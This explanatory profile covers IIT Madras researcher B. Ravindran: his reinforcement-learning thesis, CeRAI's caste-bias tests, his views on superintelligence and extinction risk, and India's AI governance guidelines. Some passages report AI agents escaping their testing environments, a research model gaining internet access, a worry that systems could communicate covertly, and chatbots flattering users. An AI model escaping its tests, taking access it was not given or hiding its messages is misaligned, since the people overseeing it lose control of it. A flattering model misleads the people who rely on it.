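# B. Ravindran, head of IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, and his public views on AI

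## His research and the centres he leads at IIT Madras

Balaraman Ravindran is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public engineering university in Chennai. His field is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He also heads the university's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which studies how to build and use AI so that it is understandable, safe, fair and answerable to the people it affects. His views carry weight in India largely because the government and financial regulators repeatedly consult him. According to his IIT Madras profile, *Professor Balaraman Ravindran*, he chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, the national framework of November 2025, served on committees of the central bank and the securities regulator, and joined a UN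 scientific panel on AI in 2026. An earlier profile in the technology publication FactorDaily called him India's foremost reinforcement learning expert.

He first trained as an electronics engineer, earning his bachelor's degree at Thiagarajar College of Engineering in Madurai in 1993. He then earned a research master's in computer science and automation at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 1996, and a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2004. His doctoral supervisor was Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. Ravindran joined IIT Madras as an assistant professor in February 2004 and has worked there ever since. By IIT Madras' count, 12 doctoral students and 46 research master's students have finished degrees under him. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly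 society, made him a fellow in 2025 for his contributions to reinforcement learning. His standing on policy comes instead from the committees and from the centres he has built.

### Reinforcement learning and the Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the learner's problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the learner can be in) and a set of actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and the reward $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate payoff. "Markov" means that these numbers depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there.

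A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Solving the problem means finding a policy that no other policy beats from any starting state, where the score is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best score the learner can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

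$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

A learner that knows neither $P$ nor $R$ can still approximate these values by acting and watching what happens. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it observes a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$ and then adjusts its estimate by a small learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

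In this basic form, every pair of a state and an action needs its own estimate and its own trials, so large problems are slow to learn. Safely cutting the number of pairs reduces the work.

### The 2004 thesis: shrinking a problem without losing its solution

For his doctorate, Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed an idea from the theory of simple computing machines. Theorists there had long used homomorphisms, maps that preserve structure, to replace a machine with a smaller one that behaves the same way. His version maps a large decision process onto a small one. A function $f$ sends each large-problem state to a small-problem state, and for every state $s$ a separate function $g_s$ sends the actions available in $s$ to actions available in $f(s)$. Several states may land on the same state, and several actions on the same action.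 With $P'$ and $R'$ for the transitions and rewards of the small problem, the map is a homomorphism if, for all states $s$ and $t$ and every action $a$ available in $s$,

$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) = \sum_{t':\, f(t')=f(t)} P(s,a,t'),$$

$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a).$$

The chance of reaching a state in the small problem must equal the total chance of reaching any of the large-problem states that map to it, and the reward must stay the same.

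The new element was $g_s$, which relabels actions separately in each state. Earlier work by Thomas Dean and Robert Givan merged two states only when the same action had the same effect in both. Ravindran gives a four-state problem that their method cannot reduce. One action in the second state has the same transitions and reward as the other action in the third. Relabelling the actions allows these two states to merge and reduces the eight state-action pairs to four.

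Induction on the number of steps left proves that the two problems have the same optimal values. With one step left, the values are equal because the rewards match. If the values agree with $m-1$ steps left, they also agree with $m$, because the transition condition lets one replace a sum over individual states with a sum over groups of merged states. In the limit, $Q^*(s,a)$ in the large problem equals $Q^*(f(s), g_s(a))$ in the small one. An optimal policy for the small problem then "lifts" to an optimal policy for the large one. In state $s$, the learner does what the small policy does in $f(s)$, dividing the probability equally among actions that carry the same label.

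A board of 10 by 10 squares shows the saving. The goal is in the north-east corner, and the player can move north, south, east or west, with every move succeeding. If the columns $x$ and the rows $y$ are numbered from 1 to 10, the goal is (10,10). Reflecting the board about the diagonal through the goal, and swapping north with east and south with west, leaves the problem unchanged. Each square $(x,y)$ above the diagonal can therefore be merged with its mirror image $(y,x)$ below it. The 90 squares off the diagonal form 45 pairs, which together with the 10 diagonal squares makes 55 states instead of 100.

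Both conditions hold. For example, going east from (3,7) leads to (4,7), which folds onto (7,4), the square reached by going north from (7,3). The function $g_s$ therefore relabels "east from (3,7)" as "north from (7,3)". On the diagonal, north and east lead to mirror-image squares, so they merge into a single action, as do south and west. Folding reduces the problem from 400 state-action pairs to 200. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, every other move gives no reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Both (3,7) and (7,3) are ten moves from the goal and have a value of $0.9^9$, about 0.39. If the solution to the smaller problem is to go east from (7,3), the lifted policy goes north from (3,7).

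Few real problems have symmetry this exact. If moves east succeed nine times in ten and moves north only eight, the symmetry is broken but may still be close enough to use. A good part of the thesis defines approximate homomorphisms and bounds how much they can reduce performance. Finding the smallest equivalent problem is also NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Another chapter covers problems in which only some parts repeat, such as a building with many similar rooms. The learner picks up one skill, such as fetching an object and leaving the room, and reuses it by working out how each new room corresponds to the template. Researchers on abstraction still use the framework.

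All of this work assumes that the reward is given. The theorem guarantees that the small problem has the same best policy as the large one, but it doesn't cover whether the rewards describe what anyone wants, or what happens to people when a system has learned from skewed data. The centre for which he is now better known works on those questions.

### Four units at one university

Ravindran heads four overlapping units at IIT Madras. The oldest is the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (RBCDSAI), which he has led since August 2017, when the German engineering company's software arm signed an agreement with the university. Bosch's *Taking the next big leap through basic and applied research* (2017) gave the funding as three to four crore rupees a year for five years (a crore is ten million). By the formal opening, Bosch was planning to invest 20 crore rupees,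 or 2.5 million euros, over five years. The listed research areas included deep learning, reinforcement learning, network analysis and interpretable machine learning. The centre says it aims to solve long-standing fundamental problems that cut across disciplines.

According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, the Robert Bosch Centre launched CeRAI, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister of state for electronics and information technology, inaugurated it on 27 April 2023. CeRAI aims to become the country's standard body for recommending guidelines and policies on responsible AI, according to the portal.

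The largest gift came next, when Sunil Wadhwani, an alumnus who co-founded the IT company IGATE, endowed a Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI with 110 crore rupees, about 13 million dollars at the time. IIT Madras (2024) announced the endowment on 30 January 2024. Ravindran is the school's founding head and also heads the university's Department of Data Science and AI. The school aims to rank among the world's top 20 for AI, and its stated purpose has included advising the government on policy from the start (Financial Express, *IIT Madras receives endowment of Rs 110 crore from Sunil Wadhwani*, 2024). According to CeRAI, the school now includes both older centres, along with AI4Bharat and a centre for biology and systems medicine.

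### How CeRAI works

The centre's research has three themes: making AI understandable, AI and safety, and AI and society. Ravindran (2023) explained the thinking behind them in a newspaper article, *The next (r)evolution. Managing human-allied Artificial Intelligence*. On understanding, he argued that people can trust a model's output only if they can see the reasons for it, in the form their own profession uses for explanations. On safety, he gave the example of a designer who promises a system that is right 93 times in 100. For medical scans, that figure doesn't show whether the system would miss illnesses in seven patients or might report a disease because an x-ray was damaged. He therefore wanted performance guarantees specific to each field, with insurance for the failures that no researcher foresees. On society, his main point was that India has its own forms of discrimination, including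 caste, and cannot simply borrow Western tests for bias.

CeRAI's *Balaraman Ravindran* lists a broader range of projects than these themes suggest. They include a method for scoring how trustworthy a model's written explanations are, work on learning safe behaviour from examples of what to avoid, a study of geographical bias in chatbots' university recommendations, and policy research on gig workers, mental health and consumer law.

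CeRAI runs as a consortium. At the launch, IIT Madras (2023) named NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, as a partner for courses and toolkits, and Vidhi Legal as a partner for a framework on public participation in AI. CMC Vellore (a hospital), RIS (a foreign ministry think tank), a chamber of commerce and a network that mentors start-ups also joined. Google was the first "platinum" member and gave one million dollars. The consortium gives the researchers access to hospitals, companies and ministries that a university department would struggle to get alone. It also means that Google, which has a large stake in Indian AI rules, helps fund a centre that writes recommendations for the people who make those rules. Nothing in the public record suggests that Google has steered the centre's results, but its stake is relevant to how one reads the centre's advice on regulation.

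### Testing language models for caste bias

The clearest example of CeRAI doing what Ravindran said India needed is a test for Indian stereotypes in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *IndiCASA* (G S, S and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,575 English sentences on caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. Ravindran is one of its five authors, four of whom are at CeRAI. The team took sentences from an earlier Indian dataset called IndiBias and had three language models write variations, some that fit a stereotype and some that reverse it. For example, a family of Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste order, lives in a cramped hut in one version and a luxurious mansion in another. Language experts then cleaned the sentences, and social scientists removed those that expressed no clear stereotype or got the culture wrong.

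The sentences serve to train a judge. Ordinary software for comparing texts treats "the Brahmin family lived in a mansion" and "the Dalit family lived in a mansion" as nearly identical, since they differ by one word. G S and colleagues retrained such software to place stereotypical sentences close together and push reversed ones away. They then gave each language model under test sentences from IndiBias with the group left blank, let it fill the gap, and had the judge sort the results. If $p$ is the share of stereotypical completions, the bias score is

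$$100\left(\left|\tfrac12 - p\right| + \left|\tfrac12 - (1-p)\right|\right) = 200\left|p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

so that 0 means an even split and 100 means that every completion leans the same way. They tested seven small models with downloadable weights. Five of them scored as follows:

| Model | Caste | Religion | Disability | Gender | Socioeconomic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
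| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 24.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-8B | 25.0 | 6.3 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 24.3 |

All seven models favoured the stereotype on disability, and none scored above 8.6 on religion. G S and colleagues suggest that the religion scores are low because developers worldwide have already worked on religious bias. The scores may instead reflect a weakness in their judge, which was worse at separating stereotypes from reversals on religion than on any other axis. A judge whose classifications are partly random will split sentences close to half and half, which produces a low score whatever the model does. The disability result also rests on little data. Most of the reported shares are multiples of 1/24, which suggests about two dozen completions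 per model, so one different answer would move the score by about eight points. The paper's text also gives different numbers from its results table (for Phi-3.5-mini on disability, 35.1 in the text and 50.0 in the table). The broad finding that these models tend to reproduce Indian stereotypes looks sound to me, but the rankings of models and axes are much less reliable.

*DECASTE*, a separate 2025 study by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, tested several leading language models for caste stereotypes and reached a similar result. The models systematically reinforced caste bias, with markedly higher scores when the comparison set Dalits and Shudras, the groups low in the caste order, against dominant castes. Ravindran and CeRAI had no part in the study; six of its seven authors work at IBM Research and the other at Dartmouth College. Because the two teams used different methods, their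 agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

### The case for frugal AI

In November 2026 CeRAI and the Wadhwani School published a white paper, "A Frugal AI Framework for India", with Ravindran as the first of five authors. The paper uses "frugal" to describe systems that deliver the most public value for the least computing power, energy and money. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026) reported its main recommendation, which is that India rely less on large, resource-intensive models and develop smaller, specialised, multilingual ones suited to its public needs and infrastructure limits. In a 2025 magazine column with Krishnan Narayanan, Ravindran had already welcomed a government call for home-grown models that handle Indian languages and particular fields.

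A model that does one job in several languages on modest hardware appeals to public services because it is cheaper to run than a large general-purpose model. But it covers only that job, so a country that takes this route needs many such models, and each needs its own testing. Small models are not necessarily fair, either. In CeRAI's own bias test, the one-billion-parameter Gemma had the lowest overall score, while Phi-3.5-mini, also a small model, came within a tenth of a point of the highest.

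## His views on superintelligence, loss of control and the harms of AI in use

Ravindran prefers small, specialised models and has doubts about the largest ones. He doesn't expect current methods to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and he isn't convinced it would be worth the money. He also thinks people talk too much about extinction and worry too little about trusting AI before it is ready. He made most of these arguments in three interviews for the Indian news site Rediff, one in December 2025 and two in September 2026.

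### Superintelligence and what it would be worth

Ravindran (2024) had already expressed this doubt in August 2024, before the interviews, in *AI is going to make our jobs easy*. He noted that even veterans of the field expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a few years, but said researchers were still working out the limits of current systems and predicted that expectations would come down in the next few years. He reasoned that big successes in AI had repeatedly led to predictions far beyond what the technology could do, and that at least twice the disappointment had led to an "AI winter", when interest and funding dried up. A month later he gave a keynote in Chennai on whether generative AI is sufficient for general intelligence, according to IIT Madras' *Digital Footprint*.

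He went further in December 2025, telling Shobha Warrier (2025), in *TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen*, that companies chasing superintelligence with current technology need enormous sums because the technology is inefficient. He didn't think this was the best way to get there, and said they could spend the money and fail. Even if they succeeded, he doubted that one superintelligent model would create much value, because the AI needed for many useful purposes already exists. He estimated that existing AI has 95% of the capability needed for a system to help every student in India. The rest is engineering and "last-mile connectivity", which means getting the service to each student, and a more powerful model wouldn't help with that.

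He would rather have many models that are good at different things, as people are. He granted that AI already beats everyone at chess and can digest more knowledge than any person, but called its improvement very uneven. He wasn't convinced that it would match human intelligence across the board, even decades from now. In September 2026 he was still asking for the economic case for superintelligence. He said in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, an interview by Warrier (2026), that pushing for superintelligence without one would create all kinds of challenges.

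In December, Ravindran predicted that the hype around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would fade because the models couldn't live up to it. But he did not expect another AI winter, because search, coding tools and other products were already valuable in many fields.

Ravindran's position on investing in more powerful AI has become less clear since December, when he said it was probably the wrong investment for anyone who wanted useful products. In June 2026, in a podcast interview for the think tank Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he discussed models that could find and exploit software flaws on their own. Two countries controlled the best of these models, and he said India should try to join them if at all possible. He argued that a country with such a model can find and patch its own flaws first, while India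 has to rely on someone else's model. The two statements are consistent only if frontier models have value beyond making useful products.

### No "clean path" to extinction

The September interviews followed a public call by the heads of several leading AI companies to slow down. When Warrier (2026) asked Ravindran about the call in *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity*, he replied that there is no "clean path" from AI development to human extermination. He argued that people have to make a long series of decisions before an AI system's output takes effect in the real world, and that someone can refuse at each step. He wants governments to provide legal guardrails and clear liability, and companies to build the technology that enforces them.

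How reassuring this is depends on whether the decisions are independent. Suppose a catastrophe needs five human approvals, each with a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of all five happening together is one in 100,000. If a single pressure, such as fear of a competitor, causes all five, the chance is one in ten.

Ravindran hasn't given a serious probability of extinction. In June he told Singh that it would be wrong to open a discussion in the Global South by announcing a "0.0001 percent existential risk", but he was mocking that way of talking, not making an estimate. He wanted the conversation to start with the basic health care, education and better government services that people there stand to gain from AI. He also named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety. The other was "explainability", though making AI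 understandable is his centre's first research theme.

He made his sharpest remarks in the interview that Warrier published on 30 September. He called it "fear-mongering" to say that AI has only scary outcomes, and said the West promotes that story to protect a "moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. In his view, Western countries keep their superiority by scaring others away from using AI. His own fear was that people would rush to deploy AI before it was ready.

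Ravindran takes misbehaving AI seriously. Ten days earlier, in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) discussed several incidents that summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of their testing environments. They blamed unchecked training runs and wanted India to have independent checks and rules granting different levels of access. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that week that such incidents had reopened a debate in India about binding oversight.

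### Keeping the decision where failure is costly

Most of these claims share the principle that humans should keep control of decisions where a failure would do great harm. He came closest to stating it in December 2025, when Warrier raised a warning from Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the American AI company Anthropic, that by 2030 people must decide whether to risk losing control of AI. Ravindran answered that people still have control and can still choose whether to give it away. He said nobody would let an automated system, with or without AI, decide whether to press the nuclear button. He thought that giving any such system full power risked a catastrophe, and that the risk was higher with AI. He concluded that people should never give up their agency "where the risk is high".

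The rule depends on how bad a failure would be, however clever the system is, so it allows a great deal of automation. In his 2024 essay he imagined an Indian village in 2047. A tractor sows and harvests, but the farmer discusses the device's recommendations with it and then decides what to do. An electronic tutor creates the children's lessons, and a parent or an expert reviews them from time to time. A medical device can refer a case to a human doctor. In his 2023 newspaper article, Ravindran had called for "AI-in-the-loop" ways of working, reversing the usual phrase "human in the loop", so that people keep doing the work and AI helps them.

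The rule also fits his objection to facial recognition in policing, which he discussed in a March 2023 interview, *How could AI be regulated without hobbling innovation?* (Nair, 2023). A false match can send an innocent person to jail. Reporters for the news site The Wire and the Pulitzer Center later found cases in Delhi in which police had arrested people solely because of a facial recognition match, without solid corroborating evidence or credible public witnesses. *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) opens with Ali, whom police arrested in March 2020. He faced the consequences for more than four and a half years.

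Those arrests also expose a weakness in the rule. Police officers made them and could have insisted on other evidence, so on paper a human made every decision. *India is building surveillance infrastructure on broken data and bad policing*, a doctoral researcher's article in Tech Policy Press, describes a similar system built on flawed data. An officer points a phone at someone's face and within seconds gets several possible matches from a state crime database. An officer who has no other way to check the matches exercises little judgement in choosing one. A human decision gives protection only when the person has the time, information and willingness to overrule the software. Ravindran's fear of hasty deployment covers part of this problem, since people who deploy a system too early usually trust it too much.

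### Emotional attachment to chatbots

He counts emotional dependence among the neglected risks. In the December interview he called the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, very weak and said many systems can now pass it. He found it "very scary" that people form an emotional connection with chatbots, confiding in them as friends and reading empathy into an algorithm that produces words.

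When Singh asked him in June which safety risk got too little attention, he chose the same one. He mentioned AI-related psychosis and described a study of people who had been rude to someone on social media. Those who discussed the incident with an AI model might be less likely to apologise, because the model told them they were right. He didn't know what would happen if this spread, especially to children. He compared it to social media, which changed how society functions before anyone had thought much about its effects. He thought there were enough researchers to study these harms at the same time as extinction and biological weapons, which some would call more urgent.

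His rule that humans should stay in charge of high-stakes decisions doesn't address this worry. Someone who confides in a chatbot isn't handing over a decision like whether to press the nuclear button, and a single conversation rarely does much harm. The harm comes from many conversations gradually changing how people deal with one another.

### Indian software jobs

Ravindran expects programming to survive as an occupation and mass recruitment to end. In December 2025 he said that Tata Consultancy Services, the Indian IT company, would no longer hire two busloads of students from a college every year, and that India could not expect software companies to employ 400,000 to 500,000 computer science graduates. He thought perhaps a few hundred thousand jobs would remain, with more of the work in structuring programs and leading projects. But AI would also make it cheaper to start a software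 company, and he foresaw many small firms selling niche coding services. He compared this to TikTok, which by his rough guess gave a couple of million people in India a livelihood that nobody had planned for. He worried about people in their forties who were too senior to start again easily and not expert enough to be indispensable, but not about the young, who he said would lead the new economy.

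In October 2026 his centre, CeRAI, published a white paper on how AI is changing work in India, which found early-career hiring and training especially at risk. Deshmukh (2026), in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, summarised The Hindu's report on the white paper. Junior staff have traditionally learned judgement by doing routine work such as resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing standard code. If AI takes that work, it is unclear how they will learn enough to do senior jobs. The white paper leaves open whether companies will have juniors supervise AI and correct its mistakes, or hire fewer juniors.

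The same findings cast doubt on his hope about small firms, because large companies can afford to build advanced models into their systems, while small ones depend more on narrow or subsidised tools. Cheap coding tools may still help a start-up that sells software. For the wider economy, his forecast of fewer graduate jobs has better support than his confidence that young people will be fine.

In June he had already called job displacement a safety issue. He sees a danger in handing a role mostly to AI, because he doesn't think AI is ready to act independently and isn't sure it will be in his lifetime.

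### The case for alarm

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people have neither the time to decide about AI nor the freedom to refuse it. Ravindran's critics would say that he assumes they have both. Russell made his case in an interview at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, reported in Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. He believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to stop the race towards superhuman systems, and said that some had told him so privately. But he thinks none can stop alone, because investors would replace anyone who tried. He therefore wants governments to act together, and compared their failure to do so to letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. He warned that AI systems could take control and human civilisation could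 become "collateral damage".

People inside the industry made similar arguments in September 2026, and *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) recounts how they spread. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon cited a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the BBC that 10%, which is 100,000 times the figure Ravindran used in mockery, seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

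In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), Ajay Kumar argues that India can't be a bystander, since superintelligence would affect everyone. He also doubts that rules based on how people use a system are enough. For example, a customer-service AI that its owners had approved for low-risk work might acquire the ability to find and correct an organisation's errors on its own. He wants India to set capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight as a system passes each one, much as laboratories take greater precautions with more dangerous pathogens.

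### Whether people lose control only by giving it away

In his December answer, Ravindran treats the loss of control as something people choose. Kumar's example directly challenges that view, because the customer-service system gains new powers after people decide to deploy it. Russell's argument weakens the point about a long chain of decisions, because competition pushes everyone in the chain the same way, as in the invented example where the odds rise from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

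An episode at OpenAI that autumn gives some support to each side. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause suggests that OpenAI had not wanted the model to have this access. If so, people can lose some control without choosing to give it up. Ravindran and Joshi had in effect accepted this when they traced rogue behaviour to training, which comes before any decision to deploy. But people at OpenAI then stopped the work, which is the kind of human intervention Ravindran relies on. The episode is consistent with his claim that people can still interrupt the path to disaster, but not with the stronger claim that they lose control only by choosing to.

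### Whether capability will keep rising fast

In 2024 he predicted that expectations would come down within a few years. There is still some time left for that, but the 2026 evidence on capability counts against him, because progress has sped up. In November METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

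A result in mathematics also makes it hard to maintain that frontier models can't deliver anything close to the hype. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer has checked the proof.

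His claim that AI's abilities are uneven holds up better. Mathematics and well-specified tasks have answers that someone can check, and neither result shows that AI can handle politics or run a hospital. In December he gave the example of a model that does mathematics very well but is no good at politics. The proof about fluids also doesn't show whether superintelligence would be worth its cost, and it doesn't weaken his argument that India already has most of the AI it needs for services such as connecting village schools. He has also adjusted his views somewhat. In June he called the pace of AI "mind-bogglingly fast" and admitted that people hadn't expected models to start finding and exploiting software flaws by themselves.

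### Whether the warnings are self-interested

The "moat" argument is his weakest claim. Samrat X and Sharma accept that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone, but point out that AI may be deadly even so. A motive to mislead is a reason to check a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Several of the people giving these warnings also have no obvious moat to protect. Russell is a professor, Hinton left Google in 2023 and Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

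The commercial logic is also doubtful, because American companies want Indian customers and would lose sales by frightening them away from AI. Ravindran told Singh in June that the companies were "not the big bad wolf", after finding Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia willing to support a shared library of safety tools. His complaint is more convincing when it is about building AI. If everyone slowed down now, the countries that are ahead might stay ahead, and Kumar, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, also considers it dangerous for superintelligence to be concentrated in two countries.

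India's priorities can also differ without anyone having lied about the risk. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern for a country that isn't yet advancing the frontier of AI. Their view supports Ravindran's emphasis on careful deployment, even if Hinton's 10% estimate is right.

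## India's AI rules and his part in writing them

Ravindran cares more about how people use AI than about how powerful it is, and his advice on regulation follows from that. His March 2023 interview with Nair was about regulating AI without hobbling innovation. In a later talk at a Mozilla conference, which Omir Kumar summarised in *Responsible Computing* for CeRAI, he argued that no single standard can cover every use, because terms such as fairness mean different things in different fields. A health system has to take gender into account, for example, while a system that grants loans on credit scores may have no reason to. He therefore wanted standards for each sector, with people from several disciplines helping to write them.

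In the same talk he compared an AI model to a car engine. A car with a good engine still needs brakes and airbags. The AI equivalents he listed included filters on a model's output, accurate data, checks after deployment, and suitable standards and laws. The comparison favours regulating the whole product rather than the model alone. It also supports mandatory rules more than he may have intended, since governments require carmakers to fit brakes.

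He also worried about a gap between engineers and lawmakers. The Indian government had issued an advisory requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. Many experts said it wouldn't work well, and the government withdrew it within days. AI safety institutes could narrow that gap, and he wanted them to serve as knowledge hubs, guide research and advise governments and regulators. India was still discussing whether to have one.

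### Two committees and a draft

The national framework began with an advisory group that the government set up in 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser. An annex to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) records that this group created a sub-committee on AI governance, which included Ravindran. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the sub-committee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions from companies, universities, think tanks, public bodies and individuals. In July it appointed a new committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review them and write the final text. MeitY released the final guidelines on 5 November 2025. LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) described them as significantly changed from the January draft.

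CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* and Ravindran's IIT Madras profile call him chairman of the 2023 sub-committee, but the official annex lists him as chairman only of the 2025 committee. It doesn't name anyone else as chairman of the earlier one.

The annex lists eleven people for the 2025 committee. They include officials from MeitY and the telecoms department, two fellows of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a partner in the law firm Trilegal and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry. None has a listed affiliation with a consumer or digital-rights group. The committee also drew on its own members' research, including an incident-reporting framework by Ravindran and Geetha Raju and a CeRAI paper on self-regulation by committee member Amlan Mohanty. CeRAI's influence is easiest to trace on those two subjects. The rest is a joint text, and Ravindran may not agree with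 all of it.

### Governing uses through existing law

The committee chose to govern applications of AI through each sector's regulator, and not to regulate the underlying technology. Based on its assessment of the risks, it concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection act covers training a model on personal data without consent.

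The Guidelines recommend amending existing laws where they fall short. One example is the law against prenatal sex selection, since someone could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing a model that reads medical scans. A larger gap concerns liability for what a chatbot writes. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries", a broad category that includes search engines and cyber cafes, from liability for other people's content, but only if they don't start the transmission, choose who receives it or change what it contains. The committee thought many systems that generate content would fail this test, and it wanted the law to settle the point.

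Seven principles, which the committee calls sutras, guide the framework:

- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The third has attracted the most attention. Its full wording puts responsible innovation ahead of caution only when all other things are equal, so it works as a tie-breaker. It gives a regulator little help with a system that is both very useful and quite dangerous.

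The committee names six kinds of risk: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It asks for special protection for children and women. To prevent loss of control, it says humans should be able to review or override a system at critical points, and circuit breakers or built-in limits should take over where software acts too fast for that, as in high-speed trading. This resembles Ravindran's own rule that people should keep the decisions where failure has serious consequences. The committee also warns that advanced systems might communicate with each other covertly, a more speculative danger than the ones he stresses in interviews. The glossary includes his phrase "human-allied AI", but as another name for keeping a human in the loop, the idea he had wanted to reverse in 2023.

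The committee favours a graded system of liability, in which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. It gives no formula for dividing blame and leaves the details to later work.

It also wants a national database of AI incidents, fed by local databases that sector regulators or other authorised bodies would run. Policymakers know little about which harms AI causes in India, and the committee wants that evidence before anyone settles on risk categories. Organisations could report their own failures confidentially and without fear of penalties. This should produce more reports, but it would also let some companies disclose harms without the victims ever finding out. Organisations must already report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, the national response team, within six hours.

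The framework would rely on three bodies. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise it. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently established, would test systems, draft standards and advise regulators and companies. Ravindran had described a similar role in his Mozilla talk, though it did not include testing. The institute would have no enforcement powers, and sector regulators would keep theirs.

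### What the committee took from the central bank

From January to July 2025 Ravindran also sat on a Reserve Bank of India committee, according to IIT Madras. The committee was known as FREE-AI, from "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement", though one annex to the Guidelines expands the name as "Responsible, Explainable and Ethical AI". It was asked to survey the use of AI in finance, identify the risks and recommend a framework for banks and other financial companies, according to the terms of reference CeRAI reproduces.

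The seven sutras come from the FREE-AI report of August 2025, and Ravindran's drafting committee adapted them for use outside finance. The central bank's committee had gone into more detail than the Guidelines do. According to their summary of its report, it wanted each institution to have an AI policy that its board approves and reviews every year. It also wanted oversight of outside vendors, defences against attacks such as poisoned training data, and a tiered system for reporting failures, including biased results.

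FREE-AI had also recommended a "tolerant" stance towards first or one-off errors, because AI systems can fail even when a company has taken reasonable care. The drafting committee noted the recommendation but left enforcement strategy to each regulator and stressed that the rule of law is paramount.

### A wrongly refused loan

A hypothetical example shows how the framework would work. A tailor applies for a loan through an app. The lender bought its scoring model from a software company, which trained it mostly on data about people with salaries. The model wrongly treats the tailor's irregular income as a sign that she won't repay, and the lender turns her down.

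| What she needs | Existing rule the committee cites | What it only recommends or expects |
|---|---|---|
| To know how the lender decided | Digital Lending Guidelines (2022), which require transparency and accountability in automated decisions | Specific disclosure of AI credit scoring |
| To challenge misuse of her data | Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) | Tools that build privacy into the system |
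| A remedy for poor service | Consumer Protection Act (2019) | Graded liability for lender and vendor |
| To show that the model is unfair to people like her | None listed for lending | Fairness audits |
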